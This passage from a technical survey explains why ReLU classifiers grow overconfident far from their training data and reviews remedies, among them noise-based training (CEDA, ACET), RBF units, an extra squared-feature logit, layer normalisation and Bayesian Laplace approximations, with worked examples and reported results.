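The argument from finitely many regions shows that the prediction eventually follows a straight line, but not how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu and colleagues prove a more precise result for trained networks. If we start at distance t from the origin and move a fixed step directly away from it, the change in the prediction per unit of distance approaches a constant as t grows. This constant can differ between directions. The difference from the constant shrinks at a rate of 1/t, so the bound on it is about ten times smaller at ten times the distance.

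The proof assumes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this idealisation, the hidden layer is infinitely wide and training is equivalent to a simpler method with a fixed kernel, a function that measures how strongly each training point influences the prediction at another point. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many regions, so there may be no last region, and the slope approaches a constant gradually. In a finite network the slope becomes exactly constant, but this may happen only after the input has crossed region borders well beyond the data.

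Xu and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that straight lines fitted their predictions outside the data with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This suggests that the straight-line behaviour can begin soon after the data end, so it matters at moderate distances too.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for some training sets, the average prediction of an infinitely wide ReLU network of any depth is unbounded. The average is over random starting weights, and they note that it equals the mean prediction of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel. The NTK of a ReLU network grows with the size of the input, whereas some other kernels fade with distance. The result covers deeper networks than Xu and colleagues' theorem, but it only establishes that such training sets exist.

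Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training data, the networks typically continued the trend learned near the edge. Suppose a network learns y = x² up to x = 5 and then continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 10. It predicts 75 at x = 10, where the true value is 100, and 175 at x = 20, where the true value is 400. The error grows with the square of the distance from the edge.

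A straight line also fails for periodic functions. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on inputs between −5 and 5, leaving out those between −1 and 1. Outside the data, networks with ReLU units diverged along straight lines, even when the target was a sine wave. Networks with tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, levelled off at a constant. The researchers also prove these limits for networks of any fixed depth and width.

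All these results concern points far from the origin, but if all training inputs have large values, points near the origin are also outside the data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies this case and finds that predictions near the origin follow a quadratic curve instead of a straight line.

### Which modern components the theorem covers

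Convolutional layers, residual layers, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling all keep a ReLU network piecewise affine. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same list as Hein and colleagues. A convolution is a weighted sum that reuses its weights at different positions, and a skip connection adds one affine function to another. Max pooling returns the largest of several affine functions, which only adds more flat borders between the affine pieces. Batch normalisation also keeps the network piecewise affine after training, because it then shifts and rescales each unit by fixed amounts.

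Hein and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to networks with smooth activations such as GELU and Swish, because these activations are curved, so the networks have no exactly affine regions. In 2021, Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. Ziyin and colleagues say their straight-line result can be extended to Swish but don't write out the proof.

Both functions approach ReLU for large positive and large negative sums. Along a straight path away from the data, the sum entering a first-layer unit either grows steadily in size, which makes the unit's output almost the same as a ReLU's, or stays fixed, which keeps the output fixed too. The first layer's outputs therefore approach straight lines, and by the same reasoning so do the outputs of each later layer, up to the logits. Confidence again approaches 1 if one logit's line has the largest slope. Replacing ReLU with GELU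 in the small example changes the confidence at x = 1 from 0.73 to 0.70, but at x = 9 it is still 0.993.

An attention layer compares one item in a sequence, the query, with the others, and uses softmax to turn the comparisons into weights for an average. These weights depend on the input, so the layer is not piecewise affine, which makes it harder to analyse. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the output of one attention layer still approaches a straight line as the query grows and the other items stay fixed. The slope depends on the layer's parameters and the number of other items, but not on those items' values. However, the proof treats each item as a single number and assumes that the layer has no normalisation, constants or information about position. Transformers, the networks built around attention, normally include normalisation,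 so this result doesn't determine how a complete transformer behaves.

Layer normalisation changes predictions far from the training data more fundamentally. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values for the current input and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 1,000 has almost no effect on its output. Ziomek and colleagues prove that even one such layer keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide trained network bounded. A bounded prediction can still be overconfident. For example, a two-class classifier whose larger logit levels off at 10 above the other has a confidence of 0.99995.

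## The view that the network or its training must change

Hein and colleagues proved that almost every ReLU network becomes fully confident far from its training data. Adjusting the network's outputs after training, for instance with a temperature, can therefore only move the problem farther from the data. Hein and colleagues saw two alternatives, which were to add a generative model that learns where the data lie or to change the network's training. They chose to change the training because other researchers had found that generative models can assign high density to inputs from outside their data.

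Rashid, Hacker and colleagues show in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence can approach 1 only if the leading logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit. Any change to the network or its training must prevent that growth. Researchers have tried four ways to do so: leveling the logits' slopes, using units whose output fades with distance, adding another logit that grows faster, and capping the logits.

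### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues' simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), mixes noise images into the training. The network minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over training images x + λ · average of log(max_k p_k(z)) over noise images z

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise. With ten classes it is 0 when the network is certain, and it reaches its minimum of −2.30 when every class has a probability of 0.1. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so half of the images in each training batch were noise.

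They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing each pixel value at random between 0 and 1. They then blurred each image, so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other, and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

CEDA lowers confidence only at the noise images themselves. Their second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), looks for the worst image near each one. Its second term is

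λ · average over z of the maximum of log(max_k p_k(u)) over all u within 0.3 of z

where "within 0.3" means that no pixel value of u differs from z by more than 0.3. To approximate this inner maximum, the algorithm takes 40 steps of size 0.0075 towards higher confidence, just enough to reach the limit of 0.3. The network then adjusts its weights to lower the confidence at the image it has found.

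For the test, the researchers generated noise images in the same way and searched around each one for the highest confidence, this time with 200 steps. The average confidences of the CIFAR-10 networks were as follows.

| Training | CIFAR-10 test images | Noise | Adversarially altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CEDA | 0.946 | 0.100 | 0.985 |
| ACET | 0.948 | 0.100 | 0.112 |

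The CEDA network has the lowest possible confidence on noise, but a small change to a noise image raises its confidence to nearly 1. ACET prevents most of these jumps. On MNIST, CEDA was already enough, with an average confidence of 0.102 on altered noise, compared with 0.162 for ACET.

These figures are weak evidence about other kinds of input because the test noise was generated in the same way as the training noise. For example, ACET hardly lowered confidence on photographs that resemble the training images. Barbu and Mou (2021) argue more generally in *The Compact Support Neural Network* that noise examples can cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, however many are used, because that space is so large.

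A rough calculation supports them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the images within 0.3 of a given one fill at most 0.6³⁰⁷² of the space of valid images, or about 10⁻⁶⁸¹. Over 100 passes through 50,000 training images, ACET uses about five million noise images, and the regions around them together cover less than 10⁻⁶⁷⁴ of the space. The low confidence on fresh noise must therefore come from generalisation, and the network isn't guaranteed to generalise in the same way to inputs that don't look like this noise.

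### What scaling still does to an ACET network

Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on the ACET networks, again looking for the factor that raised confidence on noise to 99.9%.

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Share above 95% after the values were forced back, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
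| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the factor rises from 8.1 to 45.3, but the network still reaches 99.9% confidence. The CIFAR-100 network reaches it at the same factor as before. The training penalty applies only to noise images and their close neighbours, so it constrains the slopes in the outer regions only indirectly, through the weights they share with regions nearer the data. The theorem would stop applying only if training made the leading slopes exactly equal, and a penalty on a limited range of inputs doesn't require that.

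The share in the last column was above 98% for all four ordinary networks, which looks much better, but the larger factors mostly gave the ACET networks even whiter pictures. At a factor of 45.3, only about 2% of the pixel values were below 1. At least half of the MNIST images were effectively the same completely white picture, because almost any positive value multiplied by 3 × 10¹⁵ ends up at the maximum of 1.

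Arguably, only valid pixel values matter for images, and within that range ACET does most of what its designers wanted. That argument doesn't apply to measurements without a natural ceiling, such as the intensive-care records. "Noise" is also harder to define for 588 medical statistics than for a picture. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture can solve the problem, and called for networks whose confidence provably becomes uniform far from the data.

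### Units whose response fades

They could point to an older type of network that has this property. Each unit in a radial-basis-function (RBF) network has a centre in the input space and responds most strongly there. In the version they analyse, the centres are the N training inputs x₁, …, x_N, and the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ a_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), where the sum runs over l = 1, …, N

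The number γ sets how quickly the response fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. No exponential in the sum is then larger than exp(−γr²). For two classes j and k, add up |a_jl − a_kl| over all l, and let A be the largest such total for any pair. Any two logits then differ by at most A·exp(−γr²), which shrinks towards zero as r grows. Equal logits give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

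r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 when the input is at least 2.64 units from the nearest training point, and between 0.099 and 0.101 when it is at least 3.04 units away. These bounds hold in every direction and in sufficiently wide gaps between training points.

A probability of 1/K equals the class prior only if all classes are equally common. In the intensive-care database where 87% of patients survived, this network would give a patient far from all others a 50% chance of survival. Adding the logarithm of each class's prior to its logit would fix this, because only those constants remain once the exponentials approach zero.

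*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that a shallow RBF network had low confidence when small, deliberately misleading changes to MNIST digits fooled it. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test digits. A softmax over ten classes never gives a confidence below 10%, so this network must have scored the classes differently.

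### Why such networks did not replace ReLU networks

An RBF unit's response fades with distance from its centre, which makes the network less confident far from the data but also harder to train. Training moves a unit's centre according to how quickly the unit's response changes as the centre moves. With γ = 1, that rate is 2r·exp(−r²) for an example at distance r. It is 0.74 at a distance of 1, 0.0007 at 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at 5, so training barely moves a unit that starts far from the data. A ReLU unit that is on passes the gradient back at full strength, however large its weighted sum.

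*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, similarly attributes ReLU's success over older activation functions to gradients that vanish much less in deep networks, which makes the networks much easier to train. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also notes that deeply nonlinear models are typically very hard to train.

Barbu and Mou put an RBF layer near the end of a ResNet and compared it with an ordinary ResNet. The RBF version misclassified 18.40% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 50.23% in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.99% and 26.18% for the ordinary one. Its training error was high too, so the cause was probably poor optimisation rather than overfitting. It was also worse at flagging unfamiliar images, despite the theorem's guarantee about distant inputs, which is of little use if the network hasn't learned where the familiar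 ones are.

Not every RBF network fails. In the same comparison, DUQ, which uses an RBF output layer with a special rule for updating the centres, misclassified only 6.73% of the CIFAR-10 images. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) also returns to RBF output layers, for the sake of what Bottou and Vapnik had called "rejection by lack of data".

Poor generalisation is harder to fix. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that RBF units generalise poorly because they aren't invariant to any significant transformation. A handwritten 7 shifted by three pixels is still a 7, but it can be far from the unit's stored centre. Linear units respond to every input in a certain direction, so they recognise many variants of a pattern but also respond strongly to unfamiliar inputs.

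Barbu and Mou's own design lies between the two types. Leaving out an optional constant, their unit computes

max(0, s(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w·x)

At s = 0 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. At s = 1 it is max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²), which is zero outside a ball around w. For any s above 0, the unit is positive only inside some ball, which shrinks as s increases. With one input, w = 2 and R = 1, it is positive for every positive x if s = 0, from 0.08 to 39.9 if s = 0.1, and from 1 to 3 if s = 1. Training starts with an ordinary network, and s then rises slowly as training continues. This avoids starting with units that are zero on almost all the data.

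On two interlocking half-moons of points in a plane, the finished network had a confidence of 0.5 almost everywhere except close to the data. On real images, errors began to rise before s reached 1. Barbu and Mou attribute this to the number of dimensions, which leaves the examples far apart, so the units need large balls to cover them.

In their image classifiers, the new units also form only one layer, which receives the features computed by ordinary layers. The balls therefore lie in the space of features, and Barbu and Mou warn that confident mistakes remain possible on images. Inputs very far from the training data are probably the smaller part of that risk. If an image moves outwards along a straight line, its features normally grow without limit and leave every ball. A greater danger is an unfamiliar image with pixel values of ordinary size whose features resemble those of a training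 image, because those features fall inside a ball.

### A logit that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues leave the ReLU network as it is and add one more class for unfamiliar inputs. Let G(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of these outputs, while the new one is a weighted sum of their squares:

z_new = w·G(x)² + b, with every weight in w positive

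If G grows in proportion to an input's distance t from the data, the ordinary logits grow at most like t, but the new logit grows like t². The method, PreLoad, reports an input as unfamiliar if the new class has the largest probability. It trains this class on 300,000 unrelated images so that the class is also useful nearer the data.

They prove that, in any network with this extra logit, confidence in an original class does not approach 1 in any direction. They also prove that a ReLU network with the extra logit eventually predicts the new class in almost every direction, under a condition much like that of Hein and colleagues.

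The small network from the earlier example has hidden outputs max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). Suppose both squares get a weight of 0.01 and b is −5. The first class has a probability of 0.82 at x = 2, about the same as without the new class. At x = 19 the probability is 0.9997, so the network is still badly overconfident. The new class becomes the most probable only at x = 34, and by x = 40 the first class's probability has fallen to 0.003. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and the width of the overconfident region depends on the learned weights.

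For negative x, both hidden units are off, so the new logit is always −5 and the network never classifies an input as unfamiliar, even at x = −1,000,000. The conditions of the second guarantee exclude this case. The first guarantee allows it because the confidence here is 0.5, and that guarantee only requires a confidence below 1, which even 0.99995 would satisfy.

To test inputs far from the training data, Rashid and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by 10,000. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the percentage of distant inputs it accepted, where 0 is perfect.

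| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Low confidence on unrelated images | 56.6 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 0.0 | 53.5 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. The second row shows Outlier Exposure, a method much like CEDA that uses real images instead of noise. PreLoad also scored 0 on all five datasets when the researchers moved noise images a distance of 10,000 in random directions, and when they added the extra class to an already trained network and trained it for only ten more epochs.

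The third row is the best evidence for squaring the features. Each entry is an average over five runs, and the error bar on both values of 20.0 is also 20.0. This would result if the network accepted every distant input in one run and none in the other four. An ordinary extra logit grows linearly, as the other logits do, so chance determines whether it has the steepest slope in each run, and squaring the features removes this dependence on chance.

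However, the test covers only one distance, 10,000, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are already overconfident more than a thousand times closer to the data. A network with a perfect score could still be overconfident at some smaller distances, as in the small example.

### What one normalisation layer bounds

Layer normalisation instead caps the logits by rescaling a layer's values to the same overall size for every input. As Rashid and colleagues note, this prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1 far from the training data. The cap can still be high enough to allow near-certainty.

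For a network with fixed weights, boundedness is thus easy to see. Ziomek and colleagues prove something harder, a bound on what training will produce. They consider infinitely wide, fully connected networks that gradient descent trains with squared error until convergence. Averaged over the random starting weights, the prediction at x is

Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

where X and Y are the training inputs and targets and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. For n training examples, this implies that

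|average prediction| ≤ max|y| · √(nC/λ)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X). (The paper's own formula contains the square root of the largest target. That can't be right as it stands, since doubling every target doubles the prediction. The version above follows from the same assumptions, and the conclusion that the prediction is bounded is unaffected.)

The bound is loose. Since λ can't exceed C, the bound is at least √n times the largest target. For 10,000 photographs of people aged up to 116, it would allow predicted ages of 11,600 years or more. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that their bound describes the worst case and may not be tight for typical data.

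The theorem also depends on the training process. The paper shows that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data as well as possible and still give arbitrarily large predictions elsewhere. Gradient descent from a random start doesn't reach such weights in the infinite-width limit. The theorem also doesn't directly cover classifiers, which are usually trained with cross-entropy.

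Bounding a network's predictions does not make them uncertain far from the training data. Ziomek and colleagues prove that if the network begins with a linear layer followed by normalisation, the kernel depends only on a slightly modified cosine similarity, which measures how closely two inputs point in the same direction. Suppose a training input has squared values that average 1, and the first layer's constants have a standard deviation of 0.1. The similarity between this input and a copy a thousand times as large is 0.995, where 1 means identical. The training example therefore influences the prediction for the distant copy almost as much as the prediction for itself, whereas in an RBF network its influence on the copy would have vanished.

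The normalisation removes the size of the input, which was the evidence that something was wrong. If one statistic in an intensive-care record were 10,000 times too large, it would determine the input's direction almost alone. All patients with the same fault would get nearly the same prediction, with no sign that it was unreliable.

Bounded predictions can still be more accurate. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a measure of structural similarity for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of about 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the network without it and 0.27 for XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. On small proteins, all of them scored between 0.58 and 0.61. Boosted trees are bounded too, so boundedness alone can't explain the gain, and where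 the predictions level off must also matter.

In a second test, on predicting age from photographs of faces, normalisation again improved accuracy for people from ethnic groups absent from the training data. But the photographs have ordinary pixel values, so the result has little to do with the far field. The researchers don't claim to have solved extrapolation. They note that a user may sometimes want the network to continue a linear trend, which a bounded network can't do.

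### Error bounds that grow with distance

Some recent methods are designed so that uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) defines uncertainty as the largest possible deviation between the network's prediction and any admissible target function that fits the data to within a tolerance.

Such a bound needs an assumption about how quickly the target can change. Suppose a model draws a straight line through two training points at x = 0 and x = 1, and the target's second derivative never exceeds L in size. A standard result limits the error to (L/2)·|x|·|x − 1|. For L = 2, the limit is 0.25 halfway between the points and 90 at x = 10. The target y = x² reaches this limit, since at x = 10 the line predicts 10 and the true value is 100. If the real L is larger than the assumed one, the bound is invalid, and training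 data alone can't establish L.

*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) examines DAREK, a method of this kind for networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of using a fixed activation such as ReLU. The curves consist of pieces that meet at knots, which DAREK places at selected training points. DAREK's error bound is small at the knots and larger between them.

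DAREK treats each input feature separately, so in more than one dimension the interpolation part of its error bound can be zero at points that are not training points. For example, knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2) give the first feature knots at −1 and 1 and the second feature knots at 0 and 2. The interpolation part is then also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0). Five knots in 100 dimensions produce about 10⁷⁰ such combinations, only five of which are real knots. Ataei and colleagues correct this by adding a term that depends on the distance to the nearest real knot.

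The measure of success is the share of test points at which uncertainty doesn't fall when one moves directly away from the nearest knot. The correction raised this share from about 85% to between 98% and 99% on a two-dimensional problem and a 100-dimensional face dataset, which matches a Gaussian process with less computation. But the measure is lenient, because uncertainty that stays constant also counts as success. The spread between the trees of a random forest is constant within each region, so a forest would score 100%.

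SNGP and DUE, two earlier designs, limit how much the hidden layers can distort distances and use a Gaussian process as the output layer. Ataei and colleagues point out that these methods measure distance between learned features, whereas DAREK measures it between the inputs.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) questions whether distance is the right criterion. In its experiment, the target follows a periodic law, and the training data cover 61% of one period. Many distant queries fall at a point in the cycle that the data cover, so the data and the law together determine the answer. A formula recovered from the data answered these queries with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Yet their average distance from the training data was 1.16, compared with 0.82 for queries whose answers were not determined, and an ensemble's predictions for them varied more. A detector based on distance would therefore have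 rejected many answerable queries. However, the objection depends on knowing the law, and a model that inferred the wrong period would make confident errors at every distance.

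## The view that the model should average over what the data leave open

Training returns one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. On the Bayesian view, networks are overconfident far from the data because they predict from one set alone, and the predictions of different sets may differ most where there are no data. The proposed remedy is to average the predictions from all plausible sets of weights.

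The small network from the previous examples has a first logit of max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 1) and a second logit of 0. Suppose again that its training inputs lay between −1 and 2, with only a few above 1. Output weights of 0.9 and −1.1 would then fit almost as well as 1 and −0.5. The original network gives the first class a probability of 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.82 at x = 2, while the alternative gives it 0.71 and 0.67. At x = 19, however, the original is 99.995% confident in the first class and the alternative is 94% confident in the second. Averaging their predictions gives the first class a probability of 0.53.

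### Dividing a logit by its uncertainty

Bayesian inference gives every set of weights a probability, called the posterior, which depends on how well the weights fit the data and how plausible they were beforehand. The prediction is the network's output averaged over the posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic network, so *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the posterior with a Gaussian.

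In the simplest version, only the output weights are uncertain. Let φ be the outputs of the last hidden layer, and let the output weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. In a two-class network with a single logit, that logit is then also Gaussian, with

mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ

The probability is the average of the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−a)) over this Gaussian. This average has no exact formula, but the logistic function is very close to Φ(√(π/8)·a), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With the factor √(π/8), both curves have slope ¼ at a = 0.

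The average of Φ(√(π/8)·a) is the probability that N − √(π/8)·a is below zero. This difference is Gaussian with mean −√(π/8)·m and variance 1 + (π/8)·v, so the average is Φ(√(π/8)·m / √(1 + (π/8)·v)). Converting Φ back to the logistic function gives a probability of about 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the softened logit:

s = m / √(1 + (π/8)·v)

With no variance, s is the ordinary logit. With m = 10 and v = 100, the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.83. The softened logit always has the same sign as m, so the predicted class doesn't change.

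### Why confidence levels off

Far from the data, an input stays in one region of the network, where φ normally grows in proportion to distance, so the mean m grows linearly. The variance v contains φ twice, so it grows quadratically and its square root grows linearly. The softened logit is the ratio of two quantities that grow at the same rate, so it approaches a constant.

Suppose the two output weights in the example are independent and each has a variance of 0.25. For x above 1,

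m = 0.5x + 0.5 and v = 0.25·(x² + (x − 1)²)

For large x these are close to 0.5x and 0.5x², so s approaches 0.5/√(π/16), or 1.13, and confidence tends to about 0.755, well below 1 but well above 0.5. Confidence first peaks at 0.793 near x = 4, outside the training data, and is higher there than at any training input.

This limit has a simple interpretation. Far from the data, almost every plausible network is certain of the class that its slope favours. The slope here is the sum of the two output weights, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, and is positive with probability 0.76. So 76% of the plausible networks are certain of the first class and 24% are certain of the second. (The small difference from 0.755 comes from replacing Φ with the logistic function at the end.)

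Kristiadi and colleagues prove that far-away confidence in a two-class network can't exceed

1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ)))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. In the example ‖μ‖ is 1.118 and λ is 0.25, so the bound is 0.973. It is loose because it allows for hidden outputs in proportion to the weights, 1 and −0.5, whereas ReLU outputs can't be negative and the two hidden outputs here become nearly equal.

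They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers. There, the gradient of the logit with respect to all the weights replaces φ, and it also grows at most in proportion to distance.

Averaging changes confidence little where all hidden units are off. For negative x in the example, φ is zero, so the uncertain weights have no effect and v is zero too. If the output layer also had a constant term with mean 2 and variance 0.25, confidence would be 0.87 for every negative x, compared with 0.88 without averaging.

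### How the data set the variance

The variances of 0.25 were an assumption. For real networks, Kristiadi and colleagues obtain them from a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. In a direction in which the loss has curvature h, its variance is

1 / (h + 1/σ₀²)

where σ₀² is the prior variance, the variance each weight had before training. If σ₀² is 1, a curvature of 99 gives a variance of 0.01 and a curvature of 0 gives a variance of 1. The weights therefore remain as uncertain as the prior in any direction about which the data give no information. The calculation needs no retraining, so it also works for a network that someone else has trained.

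Confidence far from the training data depends strongly on these variances. If both were a hundred times smaller in the example, the limit would be 0.99999 instead of 0.755. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a larger prior variance never raises confidence, though it lowers confidence on familiar data too. They choose σ₀² so that the network gives high probabilities to the correct classes of validation images and spreads its probabilities evenly on images of uniform noise. Like CEDA, the method relies on noise examples, but it uses them only to set this one number.

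### Tests on noise multiplied by 2,000

Kristiadi and colleagues first tested two-class networks, each trained on a pair of classes that are hard to tell apart. On uniform noise multiplied by 100, the ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8%. Applying a Laplace approximation to only the last layer reduced this to between 50.6% and 53.5% for three datasets and to 67.5% for MNIST.

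The theorem doesn't cover networks with ten or more classes, so they are a harder test. For these networks, the researchers multiplied the noise by 2,000 and also tried two approximations for all layers. The "diagonal" one treats every weight as independent, and the "Kronecker" one keeps some of the correlations within each layer. The table shows the average confidence on noise in percent.

| Training data | Ordinary | Last layer only | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
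|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

The last-layer method works very well on CIFAR-10, where its average confidence is 17.4%. It averages 100 sampled networks. If each were certain of a class chosen at random, average confidence would be about 15%, so 17.4% is close to the lowest possible with this number of samples.

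On MNIST the same method fails almost completely. An average of 99.9% means nearly all the sampled networks chose the same class with near-certainty. The AUROC was 0.096, so the ranking of familiar digits and distant noise was almost reversed. The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well on distant inputs but doesn't explain the MNIST result. Such a failure would be consistent even with the two-class theorem, since 99.9% is below 100%.

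The noise used to choose the prior variance was the same kind as the test noise, except for the multiplication. The good results therefore apply mainly to the directions in which such noise lies, and the prior variance might not work for other inputs, such as a record from a faulty sensor.

### Adding infinitely many units

The same three researchers identified the cause of the remaining overconfidence in a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). A finite network has a last border beyond which no more units switch on, so the variance there grows only quadratically. If new units kept switching on as an input moved outwards, the variance could grow faster than the square of the mean.

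With a single input, one can place ReLU units at regular intervals, so that the unit at c outputs max(0, x − c). Give each an independent random weight with mean zero. Every unit with c below x then adds (x − c)² times its weight variance to the variance of the logit. As the units become infinitely many and infinitely close together, the sum becomes an integral:

∫₀ˣ b·(x − c)² dc = b·x³/3

Here b is the weight variance per unit of length. A mirrored set of units covers negative inputs, and with several features the method computes one such term for each and averages them. The random weights have mean zero, so the extension doesn't change the mean logit. Since x³ is tiny near the origin, the extension hardly affects inputs like the training data if the data are centred and scaled to lie there.

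Far from the data, the softened logit is now a linear term divided by the square root of a cubic term, so it falls towards zero like 1/√x and confidence approaches 0.5. For K classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, under the softened-logit approximation, every class probability approaches 1/K in every direction from the origin. This includes directions in which all the network's own units are off, because the added units respond to the input directly.

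With b = 0.03, the extension adds 0.01x³ to the variance in the running example. The first-class probabilities are then as follows.

| x | Ordinary network | Gaussian output weights | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

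The approach to 0.5 can be slow, because the softened logit halves only when the distance quadruples. A larger b would speed it up but also add more variance near the data. When the researchers scaled up test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, however, the extended networks reached uniform confidence at fairly small scaling factors. The last-layer Laplace networks didn't fully reach it on any of the four datasets, and were furthest from it on MNIST.

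The added variance depends on an input's distance from the origin, not from the nearest training example, so a wide gap between two groups of training points near the origin gets little extra uncertainty. To improve this, the researchers also add such units to the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the familiar ones.

They tested this version on five sets of unfamiliar images for each training dataset, with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images it accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.6% on MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 24.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100. These images have ordinary pixel values, so the improvement probably comes from the hidden layers and is weak evidence about behavior far from the training data.

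If some classes are more common than others, adding the logarithm of each class's prior to its logit corrects the limit of an RBF network but not this limit, because the growing variance shrinks the added constant along with the rest of the logit. One would have to add the constant after softening the logits.

### The objection that uncertainty settles

Ulmer and Cinà argue that averaging doesn't make ReLU classifiers reliable at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They consider a finite number of networks, either trained separately as an ensemble or sampled from a Gaussian. As a single feature grows, each network's output settles at a fixed value, and so does any uncertainty score calculated from these outputs.

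They prove this for four common scores: the largest averaged probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability across the classes, and for two classes it ranges from 0 to 0.693. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is high only when the networks disagree.

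Suppose that far from the data, three of five networks give a patient a survival probability of 1 and the other two give 0. The averaged probability is 0.6, the variance is 0.24, and the entropy and mutual information are both 0.673. All four values stay the same as the feature grows further. If all five networks give a probability of 1, the average is 1 and the other three scores are 0, so the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network.

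This result is consistent with the theorems on Gaussian weights, in which confidence also approaches a limit. The theorems differ in their assumptions and in what they prove about that limit.

| | Ulmer and Cinà | Gaussian weights | Infinite-feature extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the average | Finitely many | Infinitely many | Infinitely many, plus infinitely many added units |
| What grows | One feature | The whole input | The whole input |
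| Number of classes | Any | Two | Any |
| Main condition | No network has a zero slope in its last region | The weights vary in every direction | The input isn't at the origin |
| Far-away confidence | Constant, possibly 1 | Constant, below 1 | 1/K |

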